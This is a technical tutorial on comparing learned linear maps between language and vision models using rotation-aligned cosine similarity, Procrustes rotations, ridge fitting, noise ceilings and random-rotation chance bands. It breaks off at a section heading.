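# Comparing learned linear maps between models with rotation-aligned cosine similarity and random-rotation chance bands

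## What is being compared, and why a plain cosine can mislead

A neural network processes its input in layers. At each layer, it represents each piece of the input, such as a word fragment or an image patch, as a list of numbers called activations. GPT-2 small, an early language model, has 768 activations per word fragment at each layer. Each list is a point in a vector space with 768 axes. The vector space containing a model's activations at a given layer is called a *representation space*.

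The simplest tool for getting from one such space to another is a *learned linear map*, a matrix $W$ fitted to data that predicts vectors in one space from vectors in the other. *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation* (2013) fitted a matrix between the word vectors of two languages from a list of known translations. To translate a new word, one multiplies its vector by the matrix and finds the word in the other language whose vector is nearest to the result. In newer work the two spaces often lie inside two language models. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) uses linear maps to transfer probes (classifiers that predict a property from the activations) and steering vectors (directions that change a model's output when added to its activations).

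The cosine similarity between two linear maps from separately trained models can be 0 even when the maps do exactly the same job, because each map is written in its own model's coordinates. A *rotation-aligned cosine* corrects for this by rotating one map into the other's coordinates before taking the cosine. The result is then compared with a *chance band*, the range of cosines that randomly chosen rotations would produce.

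### Maps, rotations and singular values

A matrix $W$ maps a vector $x$ to $Wx$. The space containing $x$ is the map's *input end*, and the space containing $Wx$ is its *output end*. Column $j$ of $W$ is where the map sends the $j$-th input axis, written in output coordinates. So every entry of $W$ depends on the choice of axes at both ends, which causes the problems described below.

Here, a *rotation* is any matrix $Q$ that preserves lengths and angles, including reflections. Mathematicians call such a matrix orthogonal. It satisfies $Q^\top Q = I$, where $Q^\top$ is $Q$ with its rows and columns exchanged and $I$ is the matrix that leaves every vector unchanged.

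Any linear map is a rotation of the input space, then a stretch along perpendicular axes, then a rotation of the output space. The stretch factors are the map's *singular values*. A rotation has all its singular values equal to 1, while a map with one large singular value and the rest near zero passes on a single direction and shrinks all others to almost nothing. The *Frobenius norm*, $\|W\|_F$, measures the overall size of a map $W$. It is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, or equivalently of the squared singular values. Rotating the input or output axes changes the matrix entries but not the singular values or the Frobenius norm.

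### Which ends the two maps share

Whether two maps can go side by side, entry by entry, depends on which spaces they have in common.

Two maps from model A to model B, one fitted on news text and one on computer code, have the same source and target spaces. Comparing them tests whether the relation between A and B depends on the data used to fit the maps. Both maps must run in the same direction. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) fits one map from A to B and another from B to A, and the entries of these two matrices do not correspond, even though they involve the same pair of models. The reverse map is also not the inverse of the forward map, which has no inverse when the two spaces have different numbers of dimensions.

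A map from A to C and a map from B to C share only their output space. We compare them to find out whether A and B relate to C in the same way, so that the same content in each ends up at the same place in C. Such pairs arise whenever more than two models are involved. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space Cross-Model Representational Alignment Without Weight Merging* (2026) fits a map between every ordered pair of five models, 20 in all, so four maps end in each model and four start from it. The rows of the A-to-C and B-to-C matrices both refer to C's axes, but the columns refer to different axes. For example, column 17 refers to A's seventeenth axis in the first matrix and to B's seventeenth axis in the second.

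Finally, one map may live inside model A and the other inside model B, with no end in common. The question is then whether the two models transform their own material in the same way. An example of a map inside one model is the Jacobian lens, which Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, estimate for 45 language, vision and multimodal models. It is a matrix that gives, averaged over many contexts, the first-order effect of a small change at one layer on the state at the last layer. To set two maps of this kind side by side takes a rotation for the input end and another for the output end. *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training* (2026) does just that for a neighbouring problem, carrying weight changes from one model to another: it solves two separate alignment problems, one per end. (If both ends of each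 map lie in the same representation space, one rotation serves for both.)

### The raw cosine

The *raw cosine* of two matrices is the sum of their entrywise products divided by the product of their Frobenius norms:

$$\cos(W_1, W_2) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} (W_1)_{ij}\,(W_2)_{ij}}{\|W_1\|_F\,\|W_2\|_F}.$$

It is the ordinary cosine between the two long vectors that result from writing out each matrix as a single list. It runs from −1 to 1 and ignores overall scale, so doubling a map changes nothing. For

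$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

the entrywise products sum to $4 + 0 + 0 + 1 = 5$, the norms are $\sqrt5$ and $\sqrt6$, and the cosine is $5/\sqrt{30} \approx 0.91$.

When both maps receive the same random inputs, centred on zero and spread evenly in all directions, the average dot product of their outputs is exactly the numerator above, and the average squared length of each map's output is its squared Frobenius norm. The raw cosine therefore measures how closely the two maps' outputs agree on the same input, averaged over all input directions. Real activations are far from evenly spread, so this average differs somewhat from the one a user of the maps would see in practice.

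Plain cosine is a valid measure when the maps share both their input space and their output space. *Characterizing Departures from Linearity in Word Translation* (2018) used it to compare translation matrices, each fitted on the neighbourhood of a different anchor word, such as "multivitamins". Matrices were more similar when their anchor words were closer in meaning. That finding makes sense only because every matrix mapped between the same two word spaces.

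### Turning the axes

Suppose now that a second laboratory has exactly the map $W_1$ but records the output space with its axes turned by 90 degrees. In its notebook the map reads

$$Q W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The singular values are still 2 and 1, and every input still goes to the same place under a different label. But the entrywise products with $W_1$ are all zero, so the raw cosine between the map and its relabeled version is zero too.

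The same cancellation happens for any 2×2 matrix, not just $W_1$, because a 90-degree turn makes each column perpendicular to its old self. More generally, if the turn is by an angle $\theta$, the cosine between any 2×2 map and its turned copy is $\cos\theta$, which is 0.5 at 60 degrees and −1 at 180. The result therefore depends only on the angle between the two people's axes, not on the map.

When the input and output spaces are both rotated, as can happen with maps inside two models, the effect on the cosine depends on the map as well as on the rotation. Suppose the input and output share a two-dimensional space whose axes are rotated by 90 degrees. The map that keeps only the first coordinate, with entries 1, 0, 0, 0, becomes the map that keeps only the second, so the cosine between the original and rotated versions is 0. The map that flips the sign of the second coordinate becomes its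 own negative, so the cosine is −1. The identity map doesn't change, so the cosine is 1.

In hundreds of dimensions, almost any random rotation of a map brings its cosine with the original near 0, whereas in two dimensions the rotation has to be close to a right angle. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) multiplied random weight matrices by *Haar-random* rotations, which are drawn uniformly from all rotations of a given dimension, and the products were almost perpendicular to the originals. A large map and a randomly rotated copy of it therefore have about the same cosine similarity as two unrelated maps.

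### Why separately trained models have no common axes

This matters in practice because separately trained models usually don't settle on the same axes. Maystre, Ortega Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Embedding Models Meet* that the loss functions behind embedding models (models that turn items into vectors for comparison) usually depend only on distances or dot products between vectors. A rotation changes neither, so every rotated version of a solution is exactly as good as the original, and training doesn't favor any one of them.

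Murphy and Brostow consider applying an invertible change of coordinates $M$ to the activations at one layer of a deep network and adjusting the later layers to undo it. The network still computes the same function, but its Jacobian-lens matrix changes from $J$ to $J M^{-1}$. Two networks with identical behaviour can therefore have different matrices, and a raw cosine between those matrices would reflect the difference in coordinates.

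$M$ need not be a rotation. It could stretch some axes and shear others, which no rotation would undo. Whether a rotation is enough for real models has to be tested, and the evidence is fairly encouraging. In *Measured or Real?*, Li and Ni (2026) trained three copies of a small image classifier on the same data, changing only the random seed, and correlated each activation dimension in one copy with the same-numbered dimension in another. The average correlation was 0.003. With a rotation fitted on half of the test images, the average on the other half rose to 0.813.

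Language models show the same pattern even when they share no training text. In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) took models that had each learned a single language and used a sentence's activations in one model to look up its translation in another. The lookup succeeded 0.2% of the time with the original coordinates, 88.7% with one fitted rotation, and 81.4% with an unrestricted linear map. They also pasted the English model's activations for a country's name into models of other languages, to see whether the predicted capital would shift towards the English model's answer. Rotated activations shifted it that way in 66–85% of cases, depending on the language. Unrotated activations did so less often than the 50% expected from a random disturbance, which suggests that vectors in the wrong coordinates can push the receiving model's output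 in the wrong direction.

Individual axes do carry some meaning that recurs between language models. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) matched each axis of one model to the best-correlated axis of another and got an average correlation of 0.27. After a random rotation of one model's axes, the average fell to 0.25. The drop was small but appeared in all 12 pairs of models they compared. The raw cosine can still mislead, because it compares axis 17 of one model only with axis 17 of the other, whereas the matching procedure could pair axis 17 with axis 402.

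The exception is models with shared ancestry. A fine-tuned model starts with its parent's axes and seems to largely keep them. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) describes a method that traces a model's origin using a plain cosine between parameter vectors, on the grounds that their directions remain stable after the initial training. It also describes a method that aligns the coordinates first.

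So when two models don't share a basis at one end of the map, a raw cosine near 0 can't tell us whether their maps are unrelated or are the same map written in different bases. We would expect a value near 0 in both cases. A value near 1 would be remarkable, but it would suggest common ancestry as much as a common function.

Comparing only quantities that no rotation can change, such as singular values, would avoid the problem but discard too much information. All rotations have the same singular values, so they can't be used to tell two rotations apart. Min and Wang (2025) prove in *DOCS* that several standard similarity indices, when applied to weight matrices, likewise give the same score to any two orthogonal matrices of the same size. To tell such maps apart, one has to keep the coordinates and find out how those of one model relate to those of the other.

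### What counts as chance

To judge whether a cosine of 0.08 after alignment is large, we need to know what values occur when there is no relation to find. The distribution of those values is called the *null distribution*. To estimate it, an analyst defines "no relation", generates many cases that fit the definition, and computes the score for each. A real score far outside this distribution is hard to attribute to chance. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) applies this approach to a different score, which measures how well the directions one component of a language model writes in line up with the directions another component reads. If one side is rotated at random, the square of the score averages exactly $1/d$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. For GPT-2 small, that average is 1/768, which corresponds to a score of about 0.036. A score of 0.08 is small on a scale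 from 0 to 1, but its square is nearly five times the chance average. Whether that is remarkable depends on how widely chance scores vary, so Wang also computes the variance and expresses each result in standard deviations from the mean.

For learned maps, "no relation" can mean that the rotation between the two models' coordinates was chosen at random. Random rotations keep each map's singular values and destroy only the correspondence between the axes, which is what we are testing.

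### From fit to test

The comparison then runs as follows. Fit the two maps under conditions similar enough that a difference between them means something. Estimate a rotation for each unshared end, using activations of both models on the same inputs and not the maps themselves. For maps from A to C and from B to C, let $Q$ be the rotation that carries A's vectors into B's coordinates. The matrix $W_{BC}\,Q$ accepts A's vectors, turns them and applies B's map, so it can stand beside $W_{AC}$, and the rotation-aligned cosine is

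$$\cos(W_{AC},\; W_{BC}\,Q).$$

For a map $W_A$ inside A and a map $W_B$ inside B, with one rotation per end, it is

$$\cos(W_A,\; Q_{\text{out}}^\top\, W_B\, Q_{\text{in}}).$$

The next step is to compute a chance band by replacing the estimated rotations with Haar-random ones, recomputing the cosine many times, and taking the central 95% of the results. If the real cosine lies above the band, the shared part still needs testing in the models themselves, because two matrices can agree along directions that neither model uses.

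## Fitting the two maps so that they can be compared

Two fitted matrices can differ because the models they map between are related in different ways. They can also differ because the fits used different texts, layers or penalty strengths, or because of random error in each fit. Cosine similarity reflects all these differences, so both fits need to use the same texts, layer and penalty strength, and the remaining random error needs to be estimated.

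### Least squares and ridge

To fit a map from model A to model C, a researcher runs both models on the same $n$ inputs and stores A's activations as the rows of a matrix $X$ and C's as the rows of $Y$. Centring comes next: subtracting each column's mean, so that every coordinate averages zero. *Least squares* then picks the matrix $W$ and offset $b$ with the smallest total squared error, $\sum_i \|y_i - Wx_i - b\|^2$. With $X$ and $Y$ centred, and $\mu_x$ and $\mu_y$ standing for the means before centring, the solution is

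$$W = Y^\top X\,(X^\top X)^{-1}, \qquad b = \mu_y - W\mu_x.$$

The offset $b$ is the *bias term*. It accounts for the difference between the two averages, so $W$ only has to describe how C's activations vary as A's vary. Without centring or a bias term, $W$ must also account for that difference. Average activations can be long vectors, so two such maps could have a high cosine merely because each maps one long average to another.

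The cosine compares only $W$, so it leaves out whatever $b$ contributes to the map. Hoy, Lutterbach and colleagues (2026) measured that contribution in *Native Geometry vs. Linear Recoverability*, using 16 image models and pictures of the same astronomical objects from two sky surveys. They fitted a map from each model's vectors for one survey to its vectors for the other. On objects left out of the fit, the map raised the average overlap between an object's ten nearest neighbours in the two sets from 2.2% to 4.2%. With $b$ removed, the median model kept 99% of that gain, and the lowest kept 92%.

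*Ridge regression* adds a penalty $\lambda\|W\|_F^2$ to the squared error, which changes the solution to

$$W_\lambda = Y^\top X\,(X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1}.$$

The principal directions of the input are the perpendicular directions in which the activations vary independently. Along a principal direction with variance $v$, ridge multiplies the least-squares answer by $nv/(nv+\lambda)$. This factor is near 1 where the inputs vary a lot and near 0 where they barely vary.

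### Noise collects where the inputs barely vary

Suppose a true map $W_*$ exists and each output coordinate also contains independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The least-squares fit then equals $W_*$ plus an error, and the error in each row of the matrix has covariance

$$\sigma^2 (X^\top X)^{-1}.$$

Along an input direction with variance $v$, the fitted map's estimation error has variance $\sigma^2/(nv)$. A direction with a hundredth of the input variance therefore has a hundred times the error variance. When the inputs vary little along a direction, the data contain little information about how the output depends on it.

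A small example shows the effect on the cosine. Suppose both spaces have 100 dimensions, and the inputs have variance 1 along ten directions and 0.01 along the other ninety. The true map preserves the ten strong directions without rescaling them and sends the rest to zero, so its squared norm is 10. We fit it on 1,000 training pairs with a noise variance of 0.1 per output coordinate, which makes half of the output variance noise. Each strong direction then adds 0.01 to the expected squared norm of the error and each weak one adds 1, for a total of 90.1, about nine times the squared norm of the true map. Two fits of this map on separate samples would have a cosine of only about $10/100.1 \approx 0.10$.

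Both fits still predict well. The noise along the weak directions has little effect on the outputs because the inputs vary little along those directions. Averaged over inputs, the error in the fitted map contributes a squared length of 1 to its predictions, while the true map contributes 10. A researcher who checked only prediction accuracy would not notice that the matrix was mostly noise.

Language models have far more weak directions than this example. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) studied how a 70-billion-parameter Llama model represents true and false statements. The activations they studied had 8,192 dimensions, but they estimated the effective dimensionality to be below 100.

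Ridge removes much of this noise. In the example, a penalty of $\lambda = 100$ multiplies the map by 0.91 along the strong directions and by 0.09 along the weak ones. This raises the expected cosine between two fits from 0.10 to 0.91.

But the penalty shrinks real structure in the weak directions as much as it shrinks noise. Suppose two true maps agree on the ten strong directions and also pass on the ninety weak ones at full strength, but in unrelated ways. Their true cosine is $10/100 = 0.10$. After ridge with the same penalty, the expected cosine is 0.84. Whether the maps count as alike depends on whether directions that the inputs seldom take matter, and using the penalty assumes that they matter little.

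### Fewer examples than dimensions

When there are fewer inputs than source dimensions, $X^\top X$ has no inverse and infinitely many matrices fit the training data equally well. Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) used ordinary least squares to fit the 20 maps in *Five Architectures, One Shared Space*. They fitted each map, which had up to $2048 \times 2048$ (about 4.2 million) entries, to 128 short training texts.

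After centring, 128 texts span at most 127 directions, so the data do not constrain what the map does in the other 1,921. Standard software usually returns the smallest matrix that fits, which has zeros along every unseen direction. A second sample of 128 texts would span different directions, so the zeros would fall elsewhere. If activations spread evenly over all 2,048 dimensions, two noise-free fits of the same map would have an expected cosine of about $127/2048 \approx 0.06$. Real activations concentrate in fewer directions, so the overlap would be larger, but the calculation shows how low the cosine can fall even with no noise and no difference between the maps.

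The maps were still useful. Gabriel and colleagues sent each held-out text's vector through a map and looked for the nearest of 32 candidates in the other model. At the last layer, the maps found the right text 82% and 85% of the time on two sets of texts, where chance is 3%. Rotations in a space reduced to 100 dimensions did better there, at 91% and 93%, as expected when data are scarce, because a rotation has far fewer free parameters. In the middle layers the maps did better, at 56–67% compared with 26–40% for the rotations. A map can pick the right text out of 32 even if most of its matrix entries are wrong, so a good retrieval score is weak evidence that the matrix's cosine with another matrix is meaningful.

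To make such a fit comparable, one can either collect several times more inputs than there are source dimensions, or reduce the source space to its leading principal components before fitting and compare the maps only in that reduced space. The components must come from the training data alone. Gabriel and colleagues first computed theirs on all the texts, including the test texts, and found that this had inflated accuracy by 0.7 to 1.9 percentage points.

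### Inputs, layers and token positions

The relation between two models is seldom exactly linear, so a fitted map is the best linear approximation for one kind of input and changes when the input does. With rotations fitted on eight kinds of English text, Gabriel and colleagues retrieved computer code and foreign-language text correctly 45% of the time. Adding those two kinds to the fit raised this to 84% and lowered accuracy on the original eight by two points. If one map were fitted on prose and the other on code, a low cosine between them could reflect the difference in text as easily as a difference between models.

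The two fits should therefore draw on the same mixture of texts. They can use different texts from that mixture, which is better for estimating noise.

Layers need to be matched by relative depth rather than by number because models have different numbers of layers, though layers at the same relative depth may not have the same function. Gabriel and colleagues found that the models in their study resembled one another least in the middle layers and more at the last. Murphy and Brostow used ridge maps to carry word vectors between five language models of 8 to 14 billion parameters, then compared each carried vector's side effects on other words with those of the receiving model's own vector. For vectors from the models' output vocabulary tables, the rank correlation between the two sets of side effects was 0.44–0.48 at 20–33% of depth. For vectors that the Jacobian lens had adjusted to the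 layer, it was 0.85–0.86. The choice of vectors can therefore matter as much as the choice of layer, and both choices have to be the same in the two fits.

The choice of token position can spoil a fit. Many language models treat the first token of a text as an *attention sink*, which absorbs surplus attention from other tokens, and its activation vector becomes very long. In three of the five models that Gabriel and colleagues studied, the first token had the longest vector in every text. For each transformer, at least one of the rules they tried for choosing a single token made the activations collapse onto one axis. A map fitted to such data describes little besides that axis. Averaging over all tokens avoided the problem, although for Mamba, the one model without attention, the last token separated the kinds of text better than the average did. If one fit uses averages and the other uses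 last tokens, their maps relate different quantities.

The noise in a fitted map falls as $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of inputs, so a map fitted on 100,000 inputs has a tenth of the noise of one fitted on 10,000. Its cosines with other maps will be higher for that reason alone. For a fair comparison across several pairs of maps, every map must be fitted on the same number of inputs, set by the smallest sample.

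### Scaling, and the way back to the original coordinates

Researchers often standardise activations before a ridge fit, dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation. This stops large coordinates from dominating, but it also changes the matrix. Let $D_x$ and $D_y$ be diagonal matrices holding the standard deviations of the source and target coordinates, and let $W$ and $b_{\text{std}}$ be the map and offset fitted on standardised data. Undoing the standardisation on both sides gives, in the notation of Hoy and colleagues,

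$$A_{\text{eff}} = D_y\, W\, D_x^{-1}, \qquad b_{\text{eff}} = \mu_y - A_{\text{eff}}\,\mu_x + D_y\, b_{\text{std}}.$$

From right to left, $D_x^{-1}$ puts a source vector into standard units, $W$ maps it, and $D_y$ converts the result to the target's units. The means and standard deviations must come from the training data.

Rotation-aligned comparison needs $A_{\text{eff}}$ rather than $W$, because dividing each axis by its own standard deviation does not commute with rotation. For example, if activations have standard deviations of 10 and 1 along two axes, standardising turns their long, thin cloud of points into a round one. If the axes are first turned by 45 degrees, both coordinates have a standard deviation of about 7.1, so standardising shrinks the cloud evenly and it stays long and thin. No rotation can match the two standardised clouds, even though the original clouds differed only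 by a rotation.

Converting the fitted map back to the original coordinates fixes this completely for a least-squares fit with enough data. With ridge, part of the problem remains, because the penalty was applied in the standardised coordinates and shrank different directions in the two cases. A ridge fit on centred data without per-axis scaling avoids this problem, because the fitted map rotates with the input axes. To make $\lambda$ comparable between two models, it is enough to divide each model's activations by a single number, such as their root-mean-square length, and to keep $\lambda/n$ equal. Undoing this scaling only multiplies each fitted map by a constant, which does not change the cosine.

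The choice matters less when the penalty is light. Hoy and colleagues fitted on 13,107 objects with $\lambda = 1$, tested on 3,277 more, and got the same main result for penalties from 0.01 to 100. On standardised data with that many objects, even $\lambda = 100$ shrinks a direction of average variance by less than 1%. Their check therefore shows that light penalties are interchangeable for the neighbour overlap they measured, but it doesn't cover heavier ones. The matrix entries may still have changed, since the smallest penalties leave the most noise in the weak directions.

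### Weighting directions by how much the inputs use them

Instead of shrinking the weak directions in the fit, one can give them less weight in the comparison. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the centred inputs, the *data-weighted cosine* of two maps with the same input and output spaces is

$$\cos_\Sigma(W_A, W_B) = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(W_A\,\Sigma\,W_B^\top)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(W_A\,\Sigma\,W_A^\top)\;\operatorname{tr}(W_B\,\Sigma\,W_B^\top)}},$$

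where the trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. As in the raw cosine, the numerator is an average dot product between the two maps' outputs, but over inputs spread as the real ones are and not evenly in all directions. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) derives a broader result of this kind for multilinear networks, which multiply linear functions of their input together: under Gaussian inputs, the average dot product of two networks' activations equals an inner product of their weights. For a purely linear map the covariance is all that is needed, and the inputs may have any distribution.

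In the 100-dimensional example, two least-squares fits of the same map have a raw cosine of about 0.10 and a data-weighted cosine of about $10/11 \approx 0.91$. If the two maps have different sources, the second must be composed with the rotation $Q$ before they are compared. The data-weighted cosine is then $\cos_\Sigma(W_{AC}, W_{BC}Q)$, with $\Sigma$ measured in A's coordinates.

The best evidence that this weighting helps comes from linear probes. A probe is a single direction, or equivalently a map with one output, and in this case the formula is called the *Mahalanobis cosine*. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues trained probes to separate true from false statements in one setting and tested them in others. They scored each probe by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one. The Mahalanobis cosine between a probe and one trained on the test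 setting explained 98% of the variation in AUROC ($R^2 = 0.98$), compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

*Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) extended the test to three language models, several layers and 24 datasets. The Mahalanobis cosine had an $R^2$ of at least 0.93 in every condition, while the ordinary cosine had an $R^2$ between 0.06 and 0.72.

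They also proved why the relation is nearly linear. Let $s$ be a probe's signal-to-noise ratio on the test data, defined as the distance between the two classes' average scores divided by the typical spread within a class. If the classes are equally common and the reference is the best possible linear probe, the Mahalanobis cosine depends only on $s$ and on how separable the classes are. For well-separated classes it approaches $s/\sqrt{4+s^2}$. If the scores within each class are also normally distributed, the AUROC is $\Phi(s/\sqrt2)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Both curves rise steeply and then level off at nearly the same rate. At $s=1$ the cosine is 0.45 and the AUROC is 0.76, and at $s=2$ they are 0.71 and 0.92. The AUROC's excess over 0.5, divided by the cosine, is 0.58 at $s=1$ and 0.60 at $s=2$.

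The linear fit worsens when the assumptions fail. $R^2$ fell to 0.83 when the weighting used only the spread within classes, and to 0.79 when the reference was the simple difference between class averages. Replacing $\Sigma$ with the variances of the individual axes was worse still, cutting $R^2$ from 0.936 to 0.002 on general language benchmarks. The Ledoit–Wolf estimate, a standard way to stabilise a noisy covariance matrix, matched the full covariance matrix there. For maps, this suggests using the full covariance matrix, which also rotates correctly with the axes.

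The weight is $\Sigma$, whereas the Mahalanobis distance between two data points uses $\Sigma^{-1}$. A probe multiplies the data, so if the data is stretched along a direction, the probe must shrink along that direction to give the same output. The same holds for each row of a map.

The theorem and the measurements concern single directions inside one model, in binary classification. They don't involve comparing matrices or applying rotations. The argument for weighting whole maps is that the numerator measures how much their outputs agree on average. The probe results make it plausible that this agreement predicts performance better than the raw cosine does.

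Weighting also has a drawback when a few directions hold nearly all the variance. In the middle layers of the four transformers that Gabriel and colleagues examined, two principal components held 98–99.8% of the variance. A data-weighted cosine would mostly measure how similarly the two maps treat those two directions. Reporting the raw cosine alongside it shows whether the maps also agree in other directions.

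The weighting also raises the similarity expected by chance, so a data-weighted cosine needs a chance band computed with the same weights. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) addresses this problem for a related measure on attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between tokens. It compares $W^\top W$ for each pair of heads instead of $W$. Its random baseline is simulated with the real data's covariance, because unrelated matrices can overlap more when the data occupy few directions.

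### The noise ceiling

Even with matched fits, noise keeps the cosine of two estimates of one map below 1. The *noise ceiling* is the value it can be expected to reach. Write the two fits as $W + E_1$ and $W + E_2$, where the errors average zero, are independent of each other and have the same expected squared norm $N$. Products involving an error average out in the numerator, leaving $\|W\|_F^2$. In the denominator each squared norm is about $\|W\|_F^2 + N$. Hence

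$$\mathbb{E}[\cos] \approx \frac{\|W\|_F^2}{\|W\|_F^2 + N} = r,$$

the share of each fit's squared norm that is signal. The approximation is good for large matrices, whose norms vary little from sample to sample. If the two fits have different shares $r_1$ and $r_2$, the ceiling is $\sqrt{r_1 r_2}$. If the true maps differ and have cosine $\rho$ with each other, the expected result is $\rho\sqrt{r_1 r_2}$, so dividing the observed cosine by the ceiling estimates $\rho$.

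To estimate $r$, one splits the training inputs into halves, fits the map on each and takes the cosine $r_h$ between the two. (Halving by document keeps neighbouring words of a text together, so that the halves do not share the same noise.) Each half-sample fit has twice the noise of the full fit, so $r_h = \|W\|_F^2/(\|W\|_F^2 + 2N)$. Solving for $N$ and substituting gives

$$r = \frac{2 r_h}{1 + r_h},$$

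which psychologists know as the Spearman–Brown formula for the reliability of a test.

If the halves have a cosine of 0.43 for each of two maps, the formula gives $0.86/1.43 \approx 0.60$, so the ceiling is 0.60. If the rotation-aligned cosine between the two maps is 0.45, the corrected value is $0.45/0.60 = 0.75$. Noise has then lowered the observed cosine considerably, but it does not account for all of the difference between the maps. The correction becomes unreliable when the ceiling is low. At a ceiling of 0.05, an error of 0.01 in the observed cosine shifts the corrected value by 0.20.

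Earlier comparisons of networks have also used ceilings. Guth and Ménard (2024), in *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs*, compared the covariances of image networks' weights after rotating them into common coordinates. For an upper limit, they sampled artificial neurons from one network's estimated covariance, re-estimated the covariance from the sample and measured its similarity to the original. They also treated the similarity between networks that differed only in their random starting weights as the highest to expect. *Lost but not erased* (2026) uses the similarity between separate speech models trained on the same language as the maximum for its scores. Retraining captures more variation than splitting the data because it includes differences between training runs, so two maps can fall well below their split-half ceiling and still be as similar as two retrained copies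 of one model.

The split-half correction assumes that the errors in the two maps are independent. They are not independent when the maps from A to C and from B to C are fitted on the same texts. The part of C's activations that neither model can predict then adds error to both fits, and this shared error can raise the cosine between the maps, sometimes above the ceiling. Fitting the two maps on separate documents from the same source prevents this. Error in the estimated rotation lowers the observed cosine but not the ceiling, so the corrected value comes out too low.

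The formula also assumes that doubling the data halves the noise relative to the signal. Ridge with a fixed penalty breaks this assumption, because the same $\lambda$ shrinks the fit more when the sample is smaller. In the 100-dimensional example with $\lambda = 100$, the true ceiling for the full fits is 0.91. Fits on halves, with $\lambda$ still at 100, shrink the noisy directions more and have a cosine of 0.93, which is higher than that of the full fits, and the formula raises it to 0.96. Halving the penalty along with the data corrects the error, since the halves then have a cosine of 0.83 and the formula returns 0.91.

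Ridge remains biased even when the penalty is scaled, and because the bias is the same in every fit, it looks like signal. The two maps from the earlier example, which agree on the strong directions and differ on the weak ones, have a true cosine of 0.10. Their ridge fits have a cosine of 0.84 and a ceiling of 0.92, so the corrected value is about 0.92. The corrected value measures the similarity of the shrunken maps rather than the true ones. A researcher can detect this difference only by refitting with lighter penalties and more data to see whether the corrected cosine stays the same.

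## Estimating the rotation from paired activations

Comparing maps that read from or write to different representation spaces requires a rotation between those spaces, which must be estimated from *paired activations*. To collect them, a researcher runs models A and B on the same inputs and stores A's activation vector $a_i$ and B's vector $b_i$ for each input $i$. The *Procrustes fit* is the rotation of A's vectors that minimizes their total squared distance to B's corresponding vectors.

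### Solving for the rotation

Assume for now that both spaces have $d$ dimensions and that both sets of activations have mean zero. The quantity to minimise over all rotations $R$ is

$$\sum_i \|R a_i - b_i\|^2 = \sum_i \|a_i\|^2 + \sum_i \|b_i\|^2 - 2\sum_i b_i^\top R\, a_i.$$

Rotations preserve lengths, so the first two sums on the right are the same for every $R$. Minimising the distance therefore means maximising the last sum. It depends on the data only through the cross-covariance matrix (here without the usual division by the number of pairs),

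$$M = \sum_i b_i a_i^\top,$$

whose entry in row $j$ and column $k$ measures how B's coordinate $j$ varies with A's coordinate $k$. In terms of $M$, the last sum is $\operatorname{tr}(R^\top M)$.

Now write $M$ as a rotation, a stretch and another rotation, $M = USV^\top$, where $S$ is diagonal and holds the singular values $s_1, \dots, s_d$. Then

$$\operatorname{tr}(R^\top U S V^\top) = \operatorname{tr}(ZS) = \sum_k z_{kk}\, s_k, \qquad Z = V^\top R^\top U.$$

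$Z$ is a product of rotations and so is itself a rotation, and no entry of a rotation matrix exceeds 1. The sum therefore can't exceed $\sum_k s_k$. It reaches that value when $Z = I$, which gives

$$R = UV^\top.$$

Li and Ni credit this solution to Schönemann (1966). The fit keeps the two rotations in the cross-covariance and discards the stretch between them.

For example, let A's vectors be $(\pm2, 0)$ and $(0, \pm1)$, and let B's partners be $(0, \pm2)$ and $(\mp1, 0)$. Then

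$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -2 \\ 8 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad R = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The singular values of $M$ are 8 and 2. Setting both to 1 gives a 90-degree rotation, which maps each of A's vectors exactly onto its paired vector.

The formula sometimes returns a reflection. This is acceptable here because nothing in training gives two models the same handedness. If a rotation is required, flipping the sign of the column of $U$ for the smallest singular value turns the reflection into one.

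### The rotation-aligned cosine

Let $W_A$ be the map on A's side of the comparison and $W_B$ the map on B's side. Let $R_{\text{in}}$ carry the input space of $W_A$ into that of $W_B$, and let $R_{\text{out}}$ do the same for the output spaces. The rotation-aligned cosine is

$$\cos(R_{\text{out}}\, W_A\, R_{\text{in}}^\top,\; W_B).$$

From right to left, $R_{\text{in}}^\top$ converts a vector from B's input coordinates to A's, $W_A$ maps it, and $R_{\text{out}}$ converts the result to B's output coordinates. The earlier formulas converted $W_B$ to A's coordinates instead. The cosine similarity is the same either way, because rotating both matrices together changes neither the sum of their entrywise products nor their norms.

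A shared end needs no rotation, so its $R$ is the identity:

| The two maps | $R_{\text{in}}$ | $R_{\text{out}}$ |
|---|---|---|
| A to B, fitted twice | identity | identity |
| A to C and B to C | from A to B | identity |
| C to A and C to B | identity | from A to B |
| inside A and inside B | from A to B, at the input layer | from A to B, at the output layer |

The first row is the raw cosine.

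### Which pairs to fit on

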